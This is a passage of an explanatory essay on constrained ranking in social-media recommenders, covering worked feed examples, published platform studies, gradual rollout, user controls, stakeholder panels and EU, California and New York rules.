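Here x is the ranking, and λ is the weight on the protected outcome, measured in units of the main goal. If S is below the floor, the term in brackets is negative, and raising λ increases the penalty for the shortfall until the ranking changes enough to remove it. If S stays above the floor without this penalty, λ is zero and the constraint has no effect. With several floors, the formula has one such term for each. Since c is fixed, each post's ranking score is its contribution to the goal plus λ times its contribution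 to the protected outcome.

Suppose the platform ranks the ten-place feed by engagement plus civility but requires an average accuracy of at least 4. The best feed is then two health myths and eight family photos, with an average accuracy of 4.2. The corresponding weight on accuracy, λ, is 0.25, which gives a myth a score of 15 + 0.25 × 1 and a photo a score of 14 + 0.25 × 5. Both come to 15.25, so the system can mix them in whatever proportion meets the minimum. A piece of reliable political reporting scores only 10 + 0.25 × 9 = 12.25 and still gets no place, so the feed is more accurate on average but contains no news.

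The platform could add other rules to bring the reporting back or keep the myths out:

| Rule | Best feed | Average accuracy | Average engagement + civility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 10 myths | 1.0 | 15.0 |
| Average accuracy of at least 4 | 2 myths, 8 photos | 4.2 | 14.2 |
| The same, with 2 places reserved for reporting | 2 reports, 4 myths, 4 photos | 4.2 | 13.6 |
| Accuracy of at least 4 for every post | 10 photos | 5.0 | 14.0 |
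| The same, with 2 places reserved for reporting | 2 reports, 8 photos | 5.8 | 13.2 |

When only a feed's average accuracy has to meet a minimum, reserving two places for reporting can increase the number of myths. The accurate reports raise the average, which here leaves room for four myths instead of two. Requiring every post to meet a minimum accuracy prevents this, but doesn't by itself add any reporting.

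The floor's effect also depends on whether it applies to each user's average or to the average across the platform. If it applies across the platform, an optimiser would show ten photos to three-quarters of users and ten health myths to the rest. Average accuracy would then be exactly 4 and the average score would be 14.25, slightly better than if everyone got the mixed feed.

Separate limits for individuals or groups can prevent this. In *Large scale multi-objective optimization*, Basu, Saha and Chatterjee (2016) describe LinkedIn's work on maximising engagement while capping complaints. They show how to add further limits, such as a separate cap for English-speaking users or a maximum of three advertisements per user per day. These make the calculation much larger, because each limit adds another variable to solve for.

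The weight on complaints also has to be accurate. If it is too low, complaints can exceed the cap, and if it is too high, the system gives up engagement unnecessarily. LinkedIn estimates the weight from a sample of users and then applies it to everyone. In one problem about how many emails to send, the old method estimated it at about 101, with a standard deviation of 128. With a much larger sample and some statistical corrections, the estimate was 12, with a standard deviation of 3.4.

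### Constraints on live platforms

Platforms have used constraints for years, but mostly to protect engagement and revenue. *Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations* (2016) describes a method that maximises clicks on LinkedIn's feed while keeping revenue above a set minimum. *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) describes a later LinkedIn system that maximises the share of sessions in which the user likes, comments on or shares a post. It allows the share of sessions with any activity on the feed, and the share in which the user applies for a recommended job, to fall by no more than 1% each. The system found better weights in 36 hours than developers had found by hand in seven days.

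Searching for such weights can expose users to rankings that break the constraints. Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, tuned Facebook's value model to maximise one outcome under three to five constraints. In one search, they adjusted 13 parameters under three constraints. Most of the first 20 settings they tried on live users were expected to break a constraint, and none of the others beat the existing ranking. After two more rounds, they found significantly better settings that met all three constraints. A simulator helped them choose what to test, but it tended to exaggerate effects, so they couldn't rely on it alone.

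A protected outcome can also fall below its floor after launch, because of an unrelated update to the recommender. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube addresses this by recalculating the weights regularly, for example every day. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube shows randomly chosen pairs of videos in prominent positions and uses people's reactions to predict what different weights would do. It then chooses the smallest weights that meet every floor, to change the ranking as little as possible.

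To test this, Chang and colleagues deliberately used a model that lowered one protected metric. The metric fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with the automatic weights. Even the smaller fall is nearly three times the 0.8% by which routine retraining moves the metric. They describe the metric only as a property of videos, and they don't report how the correction affected predicted long-term satisfaction, the ranking's main goal.

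When a constraint permits a loss, the optimiser tends to incur it. *PASTO* (2021) reports a test on a social network with hundreds of millions of daily users, which aimed to maximise watch time while allowing likes and shares to fall by up to 2% each. The best single setting raised watch time by 0.42%, but likes fell by 1.67% and shares by 1.31%. A system that used a random mixture of settings avoided these losses, raising watch time by 0.64%, likes by 0.33% and shares by 0.54%.

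Protecting several outcomes is harder because a platform may have to train a recommender for each combination of weights. Three minimum levels with ten possible weights each give 1,000 combinations. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, avoided this at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. They first trained separate recommenders to maximise responses such as likes, follows and shares. They then trained the main recommender to maximise watch time while keeping its recommendations close to theirs. In live tests, this method outperformed others on both watch time and interactions, and Kuaishou adopted it. However, staying close to a recommender that maximises likes doesn't guarantee any particular number of likes.

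None of these studies reports live results for accuracy, civility, well-being or creators' output. The companies may well monitor some of these privately. Pinterest, for example, tracks negative feedback during its tests, and Facebook and YouTube don't fully identify the metrics they protected. The published evidence shows that constraints can stop one kind of engagement from rising at the expense of another, but not that they can protect the quality of news or users' mental health, which are harder to measure and slower to change. The theorem about incomplete proxies implies that any outcome not protected by a constraint can still get worse.

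### Gradual rollout and reversal

In a gradual rollout, the platform gives a new ranking to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, and then everyone, checking its guardrail metrics at each stage. Early stages limit how many people a bad ranking can harm, but they can detect only larger effects. On a platform with a million users, groups of 10,000 can detect a change of about 0.04 standard deviations, and groups of 100,000 can detect about 0.013. Publishers may not respond until the platform has launched the ranking widely.

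Reversing a change in weights is technically easy. At Pinterest, staff can return to the old weights by changing a setting, and the system does so automatically if the personalised weights don't arrive in time. But the old weights won't necessarily bring back the old feed. Zhou and colleagues point out that engineers frequently update the models whose predictions the weights combine, so weights that suited an earlier model may not suit the current one.

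Some effects outlast the change that caused them. The extra late-night viewing in China continued for weeks after the sleep-reminder campaign, and X users went on following conservative activists after researchers switched the algorithm off. Facebook's 2025 reversal brought back only some of the reactions that news posts had lost. A platform can reload an older model and discard the data from the test, but it can't easily undo users' follows or bring back creators who left.

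A platform also has to be willing to reverse a change. Facebook's reluctance to lose "meaningful social interactions" held back a wider fix for that metric's side effects. Such reluctance is less likely to block a reversal if the platform decides before launch which results would trigger one, and if those results include a metric other than the one the change was meant to improve.

### Controls for users

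Users can correct some side effects themselves if the platform gives them a way to adjust their feeds. Few do, since on most platforms no more than a few per cent of users change their ranking settings. The controls don't always work well either. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation published a study of YouTube in which about 22,700 volunteers installed a browser extension. When a volunteer rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one type of feedback or, in a control group, none. Compared with no feedback, each control prevented this share of similar unwanted recommendations:

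| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Even the best of these would make little difference across the platform. If 3% of users pressed it and each then received 43% fewer unwanted videos, the platform's total would fall by about 1.3%, assuming these users had been receiving an average number. Those users could still benefit substantially.

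Asking people whether they like a control is a poor way to tell whether it works. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing increased satisfaction, and other research in which users didn't notice even large effects from working controls. A platform needs to compare the feeds of people who used the control with those of similar people whose requests it ignored, as Mozilla did.

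Controls also reflect only the wishes of the person using them. Somebody who asks for less politics may enjoy the feed more, but some publishers lose a reader. Users can also ask for things that harm them. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform should override a person's wish to see diet videos if it infers that they have an eating disorder. Doing so would take control away from the user and require the platform to infer a medical condition, which raises a privacy problem.

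### Letting the people affected choose the goals

A panel could represent people whom individual controls leave out, including creators and people who don't use the platform. Stray and colleagues describe a modest version. Partnership on AI asked about 40 of its members with an interest in recommender systems to pick a type of recommender, such as social media or news, and rate how important various values were for it. The members then discussed the values in small groups, and the researchers revised their list based on these discussions.

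The exercise produced a list of values with definitions, but no weights or floors. The participants came from companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups, so they didn't represent ordinary users. The exercise also didn't settle what to do when values conflict, as free expression and safety do when one person's posts make another feel threatened. Stray and colleagues list such conflicts among the field's open problems.

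Lee and colleagues went further in *WeBuildAI* (2019), a project with a charity that collects surplus food and delivers it to organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own views on how the charity should choose between recipients. For each donation, every model ranked the recipients, and the system combined the rankings by a vote. The researchers report that this made the procedure and the distribution of food fairer. A social media feed would be a harder case because it involves millions of people who want different things, and its effects are much less visible than those of a food delivery.

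Even a representative panel can choose a goal that doesn't produce what its members want. A panel that cared about reliable news might require an average accuracy of at least 4 across the ten-place feed, and get eight family photos and two health myths. Its members would be more likely to notice the problem if the platform showed them the resulting feeds before they voted. The platform would still have considerable power over the outcome if it selected the members and the options, or could ignore their decision.

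### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring platforms to check for side effects. Under Article 34, very large platforms must assess their risks at least once a year and before launching anything likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which may include testing and adapting their recommender systems. These duties have applied to the first group of platforms since August 2023.

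When platforms choose such measures, Article 35 requires them to give particular consideration to the effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and the freedom and pluralism of the media. A platform that demoted political posts to reduce a risk to elections would therefore have to consider how this affected news publishers and their readers. If a measure seriously harmed users' mental well-being, the next yearly assessment should also cover that harm, because it is one of the risks listed in the Act.

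However, the Act doesn't require a platform to measure these effects in an experiment or to keep a holdout group. Side effects outside the named risks and rights may go unnoticed. For example, small creators who lost a tenth of their views would struggle to show that this was a risk to society. Independent auditors check each platform's compliance once a year. The platform has to publish its risk assessment and the audit report, but may remove confidential information first.

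Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. This version doesn't have to be the default or chronological. It could show everyone in a country the same popular posts. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop Facebook and Instagram from switching users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one. Chronological feeds contained more material from untrustworthy sources in the 2020 experiments, but Article 38 doesn't require platforms to study what happens to people who choose the alternative.

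California and New York have gone further for minors by restricting personalised feeds unless a parent agrees. California's restrictions apply when a platform knows that a user is a minor, and a federal appeals court declined to block them in September 2025. From January 2027, California's law will also require platforms to take reasonable steps to find out which users are minors. New York's law, passed in 2024, takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules her office proposed in September 2025.

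Both laws aim to reduce compulsive use, and the experiments with chronological feeds suggest that the laws could reduce the time teenagers spend on these platforms. But the 2020 experiments included only adults, so they can't show whether teenagers would also see more untrustworthy content, or move to other apps, as some of the adults may have done. Neither state requires platforms to measure these side effects in teenagers.
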